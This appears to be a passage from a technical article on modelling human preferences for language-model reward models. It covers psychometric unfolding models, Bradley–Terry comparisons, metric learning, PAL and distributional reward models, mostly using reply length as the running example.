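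They also trained simulated robots and a simulated driver, using the true differences in reward to rank the comparisons. In three of the four tasks, ResponseRank led to higher final rewards than Bradley–Terry. With only five runs per condition, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Strength and the edge of the tolerated range

Like plain choices, even perfectly measured strengths of preference would not show which replies a person accepts, because adding a constant to the person's approval of every reply does not change those strengths. For example, one reviewer's approval of replies of 200, 300 and 400 words might be +2, +1 and −2, and another's −1, −2 and −5. Both prefer 200 words to 300 by 1 and 300 words to 400 by 3, but if positive approval means acceptance, the first accepts two of the replies and the second accepts none.

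Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that two reward functions rank all possible models the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Their payments therefore do not determine the constant for each prompt, and the edge of the tolerated range depends on that constant.

Nvidia's annotators had one answer, "neither response is valid", that gives some information about the limit of what is acceptable. It meant that both replies were unacceptable, which a rating of how much better one reply is than the other cannot show. Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from the dataset.

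## Fitting a preferred point and a tolerated range as separate parameters

Comparisons leave the edge of the tolerated range unknown, even when people also report exactly how strong each preference is. Psychologists who study attitudes often ask people to accept or reject items one at a time instead of comparing them. Since the 1990s they have fitted these answers with models that have one parameter for the preferred point and another for the width of the tolerated range.

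### Unfolding

Many psychological tests rely on the assumption that a higher level of a trait always makes a given response more likely. In an arithmetic test, for instance, more able pupils are more likely to answer any given question correctly. Coombs instead assumed that people favor whatever lies near their own position, so their approval rises as options approach that position and falls as options move past it.

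Sparks (2023) illustrates this in *A Conjoint Unfolding IRT Model Framework* with a 1972 example in which people rate cups of tea. The cups range from ice cold to steaming hot and contain no sugar, half a teaspoon or a whole one. Someone who likes half a teaspoon would give low ratings to both the unsweetened and the sweetest cups. They would also mark down a cup with the right amount of sugar at the wrong temperature.

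Coombs called the analysis "unfolding" because a rejection doesn't show whether a reply was too short or too long. If you mark reply lengths along a strip of paper and fold it at the reviewer's preferred length, the short replies lie on top of the long ones. A "no" shows roughly how far a reply is from the fold but not which half of the strip it is on, so the analyst has to unfold the strip.

Luo gives a quick way to tell which assumption suits a set of answers. If more is always better, people who say yes to one item are more likely to say yes to every other, so all items correlate positively. If people favor items near their own preferred point, neighboring items correlate positively and distant ones negatively. For example, if reviewers who accept 100-word replies also tend to accept 200-word replies but reject 500-word ones, a score that rises with length would be wrong for many of them.

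### The hyperbolic cosine model

David Andrich and Guanzhong Luo published the hyperbolic cosine model in 1993. Andrich (1995), in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*, derives it by supposing that people have three answers in mind when they give only two. A reviewer may find a reply too short, acceptable or too long. If x is the reply's position minus the preferred point, these answers have the weights

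e^(−x), e^θ and e^x

and the chance of each is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The reviewer says "no" in both of the outer cases, whose weights add up to e^x + e^(−x), or 2 cosh x. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 at zero and grows equally fast in both directions. Luo's version of the model replaces e^θ with 2 cosh ρ, which gives

P(accept) = cosh ρ / (cosh ρ + cosh d)

where d is the distance from the preferred point in either direction. At d = ρ the two terms are equal and the chance is 50%, so ρ is half the width of the tolerated range by Luo's definition, though not by Jackson's.

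To apply the model to length, let one unit of distance be 50 words. The tolerant reviewer, who prefers 200 words and accepts 100 to 300, then has ρ = 2. A less tolerant reviewer who also prefers 200 words but has ρ = 1 accepts 150 to 250.

| Reply length | d | Acceptance with ρ = 1 | Acceptance with ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 61% | 79% |
| 100 or 300 words | 2 | 29% | 50% |
| 400 words | 4 | 5% | 12% |

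The preferred point is the same in both columns, and a larger ρ raises acceptance at every length. However, 61% acceptance seems low for a reviewer's favorite length, and a smaller unit can raise it. If one unit is 10 words, ρ = 5 gives the same range of 150 to 250 words, but acceptance at 200 words is 99%.

Andrich treats the width as a property of the statement people respond to. But the formula contains only the distance between statement and person, so the width can equally be a property of a reviewer.

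Andrich tested the model on 41 people who agreed or disagreed with eight statements about capital punishment. In 1993 Andrich and Luo had set θ to log 2, or 0.69, as though it were an arbitrary unit of measurement. That choice makes ρ zero, so a person would agree with a statement only half the time even if it matched their attitude exactly. When Andrich estimated θ from the answers, he got 6.38, with a standard error of about 0.23. This raised the chance of agreement at the peak to 99.7% and reduced the measure of misfit from 123 to 18. So the data determine the width. The data were also consistent with all eight statements having the same width, although a sample of 41 people might not reveal moderate differences.

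*The JML Estimation of the Generalised Unfolding Model* (Luo, Andrich and Styles, 2011) describes a general form in which unfolding models differ only in the function used in place of the hyperbolic cosine. If that function is e^(d²), the log-odds of acceptance are ρ² − d². This is the quadratic approval curve from the first section, shifted up so that it crosses zero at the edges of the tolerated range.

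### How comparisons lose the width

Andrich also derives a model of comparisons from the same formula. Suppose a reviewer who sees two replies first decides privately whether to accept each one, with chances p₁ and p₂. If they accept exactly one, they choose it. If they accept both or neither, they have no basis for a choice and must think again. Andrich assumes that this second look does not change the relative odds of the two decisive outcomes. The chance of choosing the first reply is therefore its chance of being the only one accepted, given that exactly one is:

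P(1 over 2) = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

With the hyperbolic cosine model, p₁(1 − p₂) is proportional to cosh ρ × cosh d₂, and (1 − p₁)p₂ is proportional to cosh d₁ × cosh ρ. The factor cosh ρ appears in every term and cancels:

P(1 over 2) = cosh d₂ / (cosh d₁ + cosh d₂)

This agrees with Andrich's pairwise model for statements of equal width. The table above gives a numerical check. When a 200-word reply is compared with a 300-word one, the reviewer with ρ = 1 accepts only the shorter reply 43% of the time and only the longer one 11% of the time. For the reviewer with ρ = 2, the figures are 39.5% and 10.5%. Both reviewers choose the shorter reply 79% of the time, and their choice rates would match just as closely on every other pair.

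The log-odds of accepting a reply are log cosh ρ − log cosh d. The width ρ adds the same constant to every reply's log-odds, and this constant cancels when two replies are compared. The comparisons then follow a Bradley–Terry model with the score −log cosh d, which has a peak but no edges to mark the tolerated range. The width can therefore be estimated from acceptance of single replies, but not from comparisons between them.

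The cancellation depends on Andrich's assumption about second looks. If people instead toss a coin whenever they accept both replies or neither, the chance of choosing the first is ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2. Given replies of 300 and 400 words, the reviewer with ρ = 1 would then choose the shorter one 62% of the time, compared with 69% for the reviewer with ρ = 2, so their choices would depend on the width. But an analyst could estimate the width from those choices only by knowing how people settle undecided cases. It would be easier to ask the reviewers whether they accept each reply.

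Andrich had the same 41 people compare five of the capital-punishment statements in all ten possible pairs. The positions estimated from these comparisons correlated with those from the yes-or-no answers at 0.98 for the statements and 0.84 for the people. The second figure is more informative, because five statements that run from strongly against to strongly in favor are hard to put in the wrong order. Andrich had removed four other people whose answers were inconsistent, which probably raised both figures. Still, the two methods found similar positions, and only the yes-or-no answers could give a width.

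Comparisons can also fail to locate the preferred point. Far from that point, −log cosh d is almost a straight line, so the model turns into one where more is always better. If one unit of d is 50 words, a reviewer who wants 1,000 words and one who wants 2,000 would both choose 200 words over 100 in 88% of cases. Andrich concludes that people's positions need to be spread over the same range as the items.

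### The graded unfolding model

According to Sparks, the most popular unfolding model today is the generalized graded unfolding model, which James Roberts, John Donoghue and James Laughlin published in 2000. It adds a parameter for how sharply acceptance falls and allows for more than two answers. For yes-or-no answers, the formula that Sparks gives simplifies to

P(accept) = e^(αt) / (e^(αt) + 2 cosh(αd) − 1)

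Here α is the *discrimination* and t is a *threshold*, measured as a distance from the preferred point. The formula is close to the hyperbolic cosine model, but α now sets the unit of distance. Changing the location slides the whole curve sideways. Changing t moves the edges apart or together, and t is almost exactly half the width of the tolerated range when αt is large. Changing α makes the edges sharper or more gradual, as in this example with a threshold of 100 words:

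| Distance from preferred length | α = 0.02 per word | α = 0.1 per word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 80 words | 64% | 88% |
| 100 words | 53% | 50% |
| 120 words | 42% | 12% |

When reviewers give graded answers, such as "unacceptable", "acceptable" and "good", the model has a threshold for each step up, so it can describe a wide range of replies that a reviewer tolerates and a narrower range that they like.

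The discrimination, like the product βk, depends on how consistent the reviewer is as well as how strict. Acceptability labels can therefore be used to estimate the width separately from the slope, but not to distinguish strictness from judgment noise.

#### Fitting the model

The model can be hard to fit, mainly because the positions of both the people and the statements are usually unknown. A person who disagrees with a statement could be on either side of it, so a program may settle on a solution that fits better than similar ones but is far from the best. An early version of the model estimated the people's positions while treating the statements' positions as known, then did the reverse, and repeated both steps until the estimates stopped changing. Sparks reports that these estimates typically did not approach the true values as the sample grew. Each new person adds another unknown position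 as well as information about the statements. Luo, Andrich and Styles found the same flaw when they used this procedure for their general model, but they also found a simple correction that worked very well.

Later methods average over an assumed distribution of positions, which avoids estimating everyone's position at the same time. These methods were accurate with around 750 people and twenty questions with six possible answers each. With only two or three possible answers, they were less accurate than methods based on repeated random sampling, which can take hours. A third approach, which adds prior assumptions about the statements, took seconds and was generally more accurate than either.

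Most of these difficulties disappear for length, because the word counts are known. That leaves only the reviewer's preferred length, threshold and discrimination to estimate, which is not much harder than fitting an ordinary regression. The difficulties return for bluntness or caution if nobody has measured where each reply falls on those scales.

#### Lopsided ranges

Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, criticize the graded unfolding model for requiring acceptance to fall equally fast on both sides of the preferred point and to reach zero at both extremes. The model also gives different estimates of people's attitudes depending on whether a statement is worded positively or negatively, although rewording should only reverse the answers. In their alternative, each answer has its own points of attraction on the scale, which do not have to be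 symmetrical. Their alternative fitted a survey of attitudes to immigration better than the graded unfolding model, after allowing for the complexity of each model.

Lei and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, had already built a yes-or-no version for votes in the US House of Representatives, where the most extreme members of both parties sometimes vote together against the middle. One form of it is easy to adapt to a reviewer and a reply of b words:

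P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s₁(b − L)) + e^(s₂(b − U)))

L and U are close to the lower and upper edges of the tolerated range, and s₁ and s₂ are the slopes there. Suppose L is 150 words, U is 400, s₁ is 0.1 and s₂ is 0.02. The reviewer accepts about half the replies at L or U, but about 5% of replies 30 words below L and 35% of replies 30 words above U. This could describe someone who dislikes short answers and only slowly loses patience with long ones.

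Comparisons don't determine these edges either. Under Andrich's assumption about second looks, a reviewer with the same slopes but edges at 140 and 450 words would make the same choices. The slopes determine how far adding a constant to approval moves each edge.

#### Response times

Sparks adds response times to the graded unfolding model. The idea is that people answer quickly when an item is very close to their own position or very far from it, and slowly in between, where it is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly objectionable. In personality tests that assume more is always better, answers instead tend to be slowest when the item is closest to the person's own position.

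In Sparks's simulations, the average response time in milliseconds was 4,500 + 400d² − 20d⁴, where d is the distance between the person's position and the item's. The average was therefore 4.5 seconds for an item at the person's own position, rose to 6.5 seconds at a distance of about 3.2 units, and fell to 2 seconds at a distance of 5. Fitting the times and answers together gave more precise estimates than fitting the answers alone.

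This was a favorable test because the simulated people followed the same kind of curve the model assumed. The curve also had the same coefficients for everyone, so the times mainly help show how far a person is from an item, not how wide their tolerated range is. Real labeling times would probably help less, given how much they depended on text length in MultiPref.

### Several behavior dimensions at once

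Researchers in machine learning have extended the preferred point to many dimensions. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate it together with a *Mahalanobis metric*, a measure of distance that can give each dimension a different weight. If x lists a reply's position on every dimension and u lists the preferred positions, the squared distance is

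(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u)

This is the quadratic approval curve with its sign flipped and the single strictness k replaced by a matrix M. Each number on the diagonal of M is the weight on one dimension. In the earlier trade-off, length would have a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 625.

The other entries show how dimensions interact. If the entry for length and caution is −10, the best length rises by 10 words for each extra point of caution, perhaps because caveats add words. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shopper whose preferred shoe material changes when the price rises from $50 to $200.

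#### How many comparisons

To estimate M and u, Xu and Davenport write out the difference between two squared distances:

x₁ᵀMx₁ − x₂ᵀMx₂ − 2uᵀM(x₁ − x₂)

The term uᵀMu cancels because it is the same for both replies. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) treats −2Mu as a single list of unknowns, which turns the problem into a set of linear equations and makes it possible to count how many answers are needed.

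With D dimensions, M contains D(D + 1)/2 separate numbers and u contains D. For ten dimensions, one person must supply at least 55 + 10 = 65 measurements. If K people share the same M but have their own preferred points, they need 55 + 10K measurements in total, or 11 each when K = 55. These counts assume that people state exactly how much closer one reply is than another. For noisy choices, Canal and colleagues prove that the number needed per person grows similarly, roughly in proportion to D + D²/K.

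Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if nobody makes more than D comparisons, the answers generally reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many people. This happens even with one dimension and one comparison per person. A reviewer who prefers 200 words to 300 by exactly 1 unit of approval could have k = 0.0001 and a preferred length of 200 words, or k = 0.0025 and a preferred length of 248. Adding reviewers doesn't help determine k, because each new answer also fits either value, given a suitable preferred length for that reviewer.

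This is a serious obstacle when the dimensions come from a language model. Such models represent a text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, so each person would have to make more comparisons than the list has numbers. Wang, So and Vinayak show that when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, one can learn the metric within each group from a few comparisons per person and then combine the results.

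#### What the metric leaves open

Even with enough comparisons, consistent choices determine M only up to scale because, as Xu and Davenport point out, multiplying M by any positive number changes neither the preferred point nor the ranking of the items. M therefore shows relative but not overall strictness. Canal and colleagues can recover the scale from noisy choices if they assume a particular relation between distance and the probability of each choice. The recovered scale also reflects the person's consistency, as the product βk does.

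The preferred point can also be recovered only on dimensions that affect the person's choices. For example, someone who doesn't care about formality at all has no preferred level of it to estimate.

A shared M assumes that people differ in what they want but not in how much each deviation matters. Canal and colleagues tested this on 48 people who had judged every pair of 37 colors. The shared metric depended mostly on lightness. It predicted choices much better than ordinary distance in a color space designed to match human perception, so two colors can look very different without people caring much about the difference. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, the shared metric also did slightly better than a separate one for each person. The separate metrics appeared to do better with many more pairs, which suggests that people did weigh the dimensions differently.

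### PAL

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) brought ideal points to language model training in *PAL*. They observe that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can be read as an ideal-point model in which the score stands in for a distance. The choice of space for measuring that distance then matters, because distances between raw embeddings may not match human judgments of similarity.

In PAL, a small neural network shared by all users maps the embeddings into a new space. Each person's preferred point is a weighted average of a few *prototypes*, which are also shared. With two prototypes, someone's point might be 70% the first and 30% the second. Adding a new user requires learning only these weights, so a handful of comparisons may be enough.

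PAL has two versions. PAL-A scores a reply by its squared distance from the person's point. PAL-B gives each person a direction that depends on the prompt, and scores a reply by how closely the reply's direction matches the person's.

PAL-A and PAL-B represent people with intermediate preferences differently. Suppose one prototype represents a preference for long replies and the other a preference for short ones. PAL-A can place a person who wants medium-length replies halfway between them. In PAL-B, two exactly opposite directions cancel at the halfway point, so the person appears not to care about length. PAL-B can therefore make a moderate preferred point look like wide tolerance.

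#### Results

The 2024 version correctly predicted about 59% of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, slightly behind a much larger personalized model at 62%. Using five prototypes instead of one raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the people who labeled such datasets followed strict instructions about what counts as better, so their answers reflect the instructions more than their own tastes. In a similar dataset of generated images, people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person had judged.

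They therefore also tested PAL on data with artificial disagreement, adding color filters to the images and giving simulated groups of users different favorite filters. At one setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences.

The final version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of the Reddit data in which summary length determined the choices. A majority group always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter. PAL-B correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for people in the training data. For new people, it predicted 91.6% after seeing ten comparisons from each, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalized method.

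This is good evidence that a few comparisons can show which group a person belongs to. But nobody in the data preferred a middle length, so a model only had to learn the right direction for each group. The most accurate model, PAL-B, scores directions instead of distances. PAL has no parameter for the width of the tolerated range, and it lets the relation between distance and choice vary between people but doesn't estimate it. It therefore has no separate parameters for differences in strictness and consistency.

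#### After PAL

Some later work has moved further from the idea of a peak. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes its own version of PAL as a baseline. This version scores a reply by the dot product of its embedding and the person's ideal point, rather than the distance between them. Unless all embeddings have the same norm, this score keeps rising in the direction of the ideal point instead of peaking there.

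Other recent methods build each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. Such a sum can have a peak only if the shared functions do. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the shared functions probabilistic. It illustrates the need for personal rewards with two users, one who prefers a formal reply and one who prefers a casual reply. A single shared reward would give both replies about the same score.

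### What a practitioner has to supply

The first requirement is a behavior dimension along which replies can be ordered, preferably one with a natural unit such as words. Reviewers also have to judge replies along that dimension, and Luo's pattern of correlations can help check whether they do. One or two named dimensions are much more practical than a whole embedding, because each person then needs to make only a few more comparisons than there are dimensions.

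The second is a set of replies on both sides of the peak, since comparisons on one side alone can lose the location.

The third is a number of acceptability labels. If comparisons have already established the preferred length and the unit of distance, the width is the only unknown left, and acceptance at a single length is enough to find it. Rearranging the hyperbolic cosine model gives

cosh ρ = cosh d × p / (1 − p)

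where p is the share of replies at distance d that the reviewer accepts. With a preferred length of 200 words and a unit of 50, accepting half of the 300-word replies means ρ = 2, and accepting 29% of them means ρ = 1.

In practice it would be better to collect labels at several lengths. The unit may differ between the yes-or-no task and the comparison task, since people can be more consistent at one than the other. In Andrich's study, the yes-or-no answers spread the statements further apart than the comparisons did, although some of that difference came from the estimation method. Labels on both sides of the preferred length also show whether the tolerated range is lopsided.

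The number of labels depends on how sharp the edge is. With a discrimination of 0.02 per word, 25 labels close to an edge would locate it with a standard error of about 20 words, assuming the slope is known. With 100 labels the error would be about 10 words. If the discrimination were 0.1, 25 labels would be enough for an error of about 4 words. (A later section describes a method that uses labels with two different thresholds.)

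The labels should also record who gave them, so that disagreement between annotators isn't mistaken for a wide tolerated range. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives annotators' identities as an example of information that is often missing when developers want to train one model for people who disagree.

Finally, reviewers who reject a reply could say whether it was too short or too long. This takes almost no extra time and removes the ambiguity that makes unfolding necessary. The analyst would then see all three answers behind the hyperbolic cosine model and could use a standard model for ordered answers, which is much easier to fit.

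## When reward models predict a spread of scores

The unfolding models give each reviewer a curve, and the tolerated range is a stretch of that curve. A distributional reward model instead predicts a spread of possible scores for each reply. A wide spread can mean that people are strict about what they get, so it is not a reliable sign of tolerance.

The spread describes the scores for a single reply, whereas a tolerated range describes how much replies can vary and still be acceptable to one person. Suppose every reviewer wants 200 words and answers consistently. If they all give a 300-word reply the same score, its spread is zero whether they are strict or tolerant.

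Suppose half the reviewers want 100 words and half want 300, and each reviewer's score falls from 0 by k times the square of the distance from their preferred length. If they are tolerant (k = 0.0001), a 100-word reply gets 0 from the first group and −4 from the second, a standard deviation of 2. If they are strict (k = 0.0025), it gets 0 and −100, a standard deviation of 50, which is 25 times as wide. At 200 words the spread is zero in both cases, because both groups give that length the same score.

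### Three sources of spread

Suppose two reviewers rate a reply 4 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. If they give the same ratings a week later, they disagree about the reply. If they swap ratings, the difference looks more like noise in their judgments. A reward model may also predict a wide spread because its training data included no similar replies, even if both reviewers would rate the reply 3 every time.

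Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the variance of a new rating as the sum of these three parts:

Var(rating) = σ̄² + E[τ²] + Var(m)

Here σ̄² is the average noise in one person's ratings, τ² is the variance between people's settled opinions, and Var(m) is the model's uncertainty about the average opinion m. Collecting more labels shrinks only Var(m). We can't separate σ̄² from τ² with one rating per person, because the reviewers above give 4 and 0 the first time in either case.

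Lail tested whether ignorance, at least, can be separated from the other sources of spread. A language model read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how each would land, and a statistical model then combined its predictions with up to ten real rolls per die. With more rolls, the estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimated randomness of the dice stayed at 0.85–0.87, close to the true 0.892. The language model's stated confidence did not indicate its error, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions contained no information.

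Lail also used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Buying extra labels where estimated ignorance was highest removed 83% more error than buying them where the total spread was widest. But buying them for the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the sources of uncertainty separately from the start. It trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and treats differences between their estimates as ignorance. It measures human variation from several annotations of the same action. If different people provide those annotations, this measure of human variation still mixes disagreement between them with noise.

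The meaning of the spread also depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that in the Bradley–Terry model, all the randomness in people's choices comes from the act of choosing, so any uncertainty about the reward itself must be due to ignorance. Gaussian reward models, which give each reply a bell-shaped distribution of scores, assume that the reward varies too. Researchers could therefore train both kinds of model on the same choices and get spreads that mean different things.

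### How a divided pool looks tolerant

Most reward models predict only one score per reply, so they can't record disagreement as a spread of scores. Disagreement affects the slope of the learned curve instead. Suppose βk = 1/5000 for everyone in the two groups who want 100 and 300 words. Given a choice between 200 and 300 words, the first group nearly always chooses 200 and the second chooses it 12% of the time, which averages to 56%. The table compares this pool with reviewers who all want 200 words.

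| Choice | Half want 100 words, half want 300 | All want 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 over 300 words | 56% (log-odds 0.23) | 88% (log-odds 2) |
| 300 over 400 words | 94% (log-odds 2.76) | 99.8% (log-odds 6) |
| 200 over 400 words | 75% (log-odds 1.10) | Almost 100% (log-odds 8) |

Judging by the first row, the pool is over eight times more lenient than reviewers who all want 200 words, although each reviewer in it is just as strict. Lengths of 100 and 300 words do equally well against 200, so the learned reward peaks at 200 words. No reviewer prefers that length, and each would choose their own preferred length over it 88% of the time.

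The slope becomes steep beyond 300 words because both groups want something shorter. Together, the first two rows therefore suggest one person who tolerates any length from 100 to 300 words.

The mistake is visible in the third row. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add, so the first two rows imply log-odds of 2.99 for choosing 200 words over 400, or a probability of 95%. The pool chooses 200 words only 75% of the time. A single tolerant reviewer who followed the Bradley–Terry model would not produce this mismatch. Detecting it requires many judgments of three or more replies to the same prompt, which datasets like HelpSteer2 rarely contain. Recording who made each choice is easier, and models such as PAL use that record to give each person their own preferred point.

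Averaging approval ratings would do less damage than pooling choices. With quadratic curves, the two groups' average approval is −k[(b − 200)² + 100²]. The peak is still at a length nobody prefers, but the curve keeps the reviewers' true strictness k. (Jackson's crystallization index, computed from the same ratings, would show that they disagree.)

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns from data with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or how carefully they read. They prove that if the data cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which is the average chance of beating another reply. The name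 comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

A reply's Borda count depends on which other replies are in the data. Here are the counts for the divided pool, with and without a 400-word reply:

| Reply length | Three lengths compared | Four lengths compared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| 200 words | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| 300 words | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| 400 words | – | 26.9% |

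Adding a 400-word reply, which is nobody's favorite, moves the peak from 200 words to 300. Nearly everyone chooses 300 words over 400, but the reviewers who want 300 are indifferent between 200 and 400, so the 200-word reply gains fewer wins than the 300-word reply. A developer could therefore shift the apparent preferred length by adding some long replies to the data, even if no reviewer's preferences changed.

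The Borda count also discards how strict each person is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people choose without noise, the count amounts to replacing each person's approval of a reply with its percentile among all the replies, then averaging over people. A strict reviewer and a tolerant one who rank the replies identically have the same percentiles, so they influence the result equally.

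Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of approval when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average approval by 3.2 units, but 80% of users prefer the reply that leaves it out. They prove that no algorithm that sees only pooled comparisons can always rank replies by average approval, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar point about individuals with their theorem about choosing between models.

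The ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. Careless reading may roughly meet this condition, but the two groups above do not, because their approval differs greatly at 100 words and not at all at 200.

#### Learning a mean and a variance

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each reply. In the first version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If people chose reply 1 over reply 2, the loss is

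−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the second version, the model predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that a score drawn for the chosen reply beats one drawn for the other, with ties counting as half. Neither version is meant to measure ignorance, and both can report a spread even after unlimited training. The spread mixes disagreement with judgment noise.

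The researchers tested both versions on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to which pair. They measured r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the replies' mean scores. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The drop reflected the mix of two standards in the data, and each group of annotators could still have applied its own standard very strictly.

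They then scored each reply by the first percentile of its predicted distribution, which penalizes replies with a wide spread. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, the second version preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 13.4% of the time with this scoring, down from 32.1% without it. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. Penalizing the spread would make no sense here if it measured tolerance.

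### Contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used individual annotators' judgments to study real disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

They read samples of contested pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of cases in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the replies to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Format, unclear requests and matters of taste were also common. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% of cases in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

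Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That seems plausible for the necklace question. However, they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, which can't show whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons about a third of the time.

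Standard reward models hardly distinguish contested pairs of responses from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings by minimizing squared error. The average gap between the scores it gave the two responses was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most of them called a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for taking a side when annotators were strongly divided as when they agreed. Language models acting as judges also named a winner about as often for MultiPref's contested pairs (73.8%) as for the agreed ones (73.1%).

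The researchers also checked how well each reward model could detect strongly contested pairs. The table shows the chance that a method rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 50%. For models that give each response a single score, a small gap between the two scores counted as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
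|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 45.8% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all choices | 43.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 54.9% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 61.5% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Five score categories | – | 64.8% | 65.9% |

Single scores did slightly worse than guessing at detection. The original loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues helped with detection but greatly reduced accuracy in predicting annotators' choices. Zhang and colleagues improved the loss in two ways.

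The first change was to use graded labels. A score difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything above that as a significant preference. These boundaries set a scale for the spread. If the score difference between two replies has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the first reply scores higher 84% of the time. The same is true if the mean and standard deviation are both 2, but the predicted chance that people call the first reply significantly better rises from 31% to 60%.

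Zhang and colleagues' second change allows for correlated scores. The original loss treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, as if a different person had judged each one. But a generous annotator may like both replies, so they subtract 2ρs₁s₂ from the variance of the difference, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores. They set the correlation ρ higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. Differences in generosity widen the spread of ratings without affecting anyone's choices, so comparisons alone can't measure that part of the spread.

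The five-category model learned the distribution of ratings that annotators gave each reply. It identified contested replies by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings. This method did best, perhaps because a bell curve can't represent ratings split between two extremes with none in the middle. But its score of 64.8% means it still ranked the wrong pair higher about a third of the time.

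### Scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the category design further. It uses a language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the distribution of scores for a reply. If p₁ is the distribution for the chosen reply and p₂ the one for the other, the model's chance of getting the choice right is

P = Σₛ p₁(s) · Σₜ₍ₜ<ₛ₎ p₂(t)

and the loss is −log P. Shifting probability from a score s to s + 1 for the chosen reply increases P by p₂(s) for each unit shifted. Training therefore never loses by raising the chosen reply's scores or by lowering the other's, and it tends to push them toward 9 and 1.

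Comparisons determine the order of the scores much better than the distances between them. Suppose reply B always scores 5 and reply A beats it 70% of the time. A might score 6 in 70% of cases and 4 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.9, or 9 in 70% of cases and 1 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Both distributions predict the same choices against B, so comparisons with B can't show which spread is right.

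To give the scores a fixed meaning, the researchers added the labels "bad" for scores of 1–3, "normal" for 4–6 and "good" for 7–9. An AI system produced most of the labels for general prompts, with some manual correction. Tying scores to labels in this way is similar to using acceptability labels to find the edge of a tolerated range.

They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks without the labels and 73.9% with them, so the labels did little for accuracy overall. The labels improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Training the same base model with a Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered the benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

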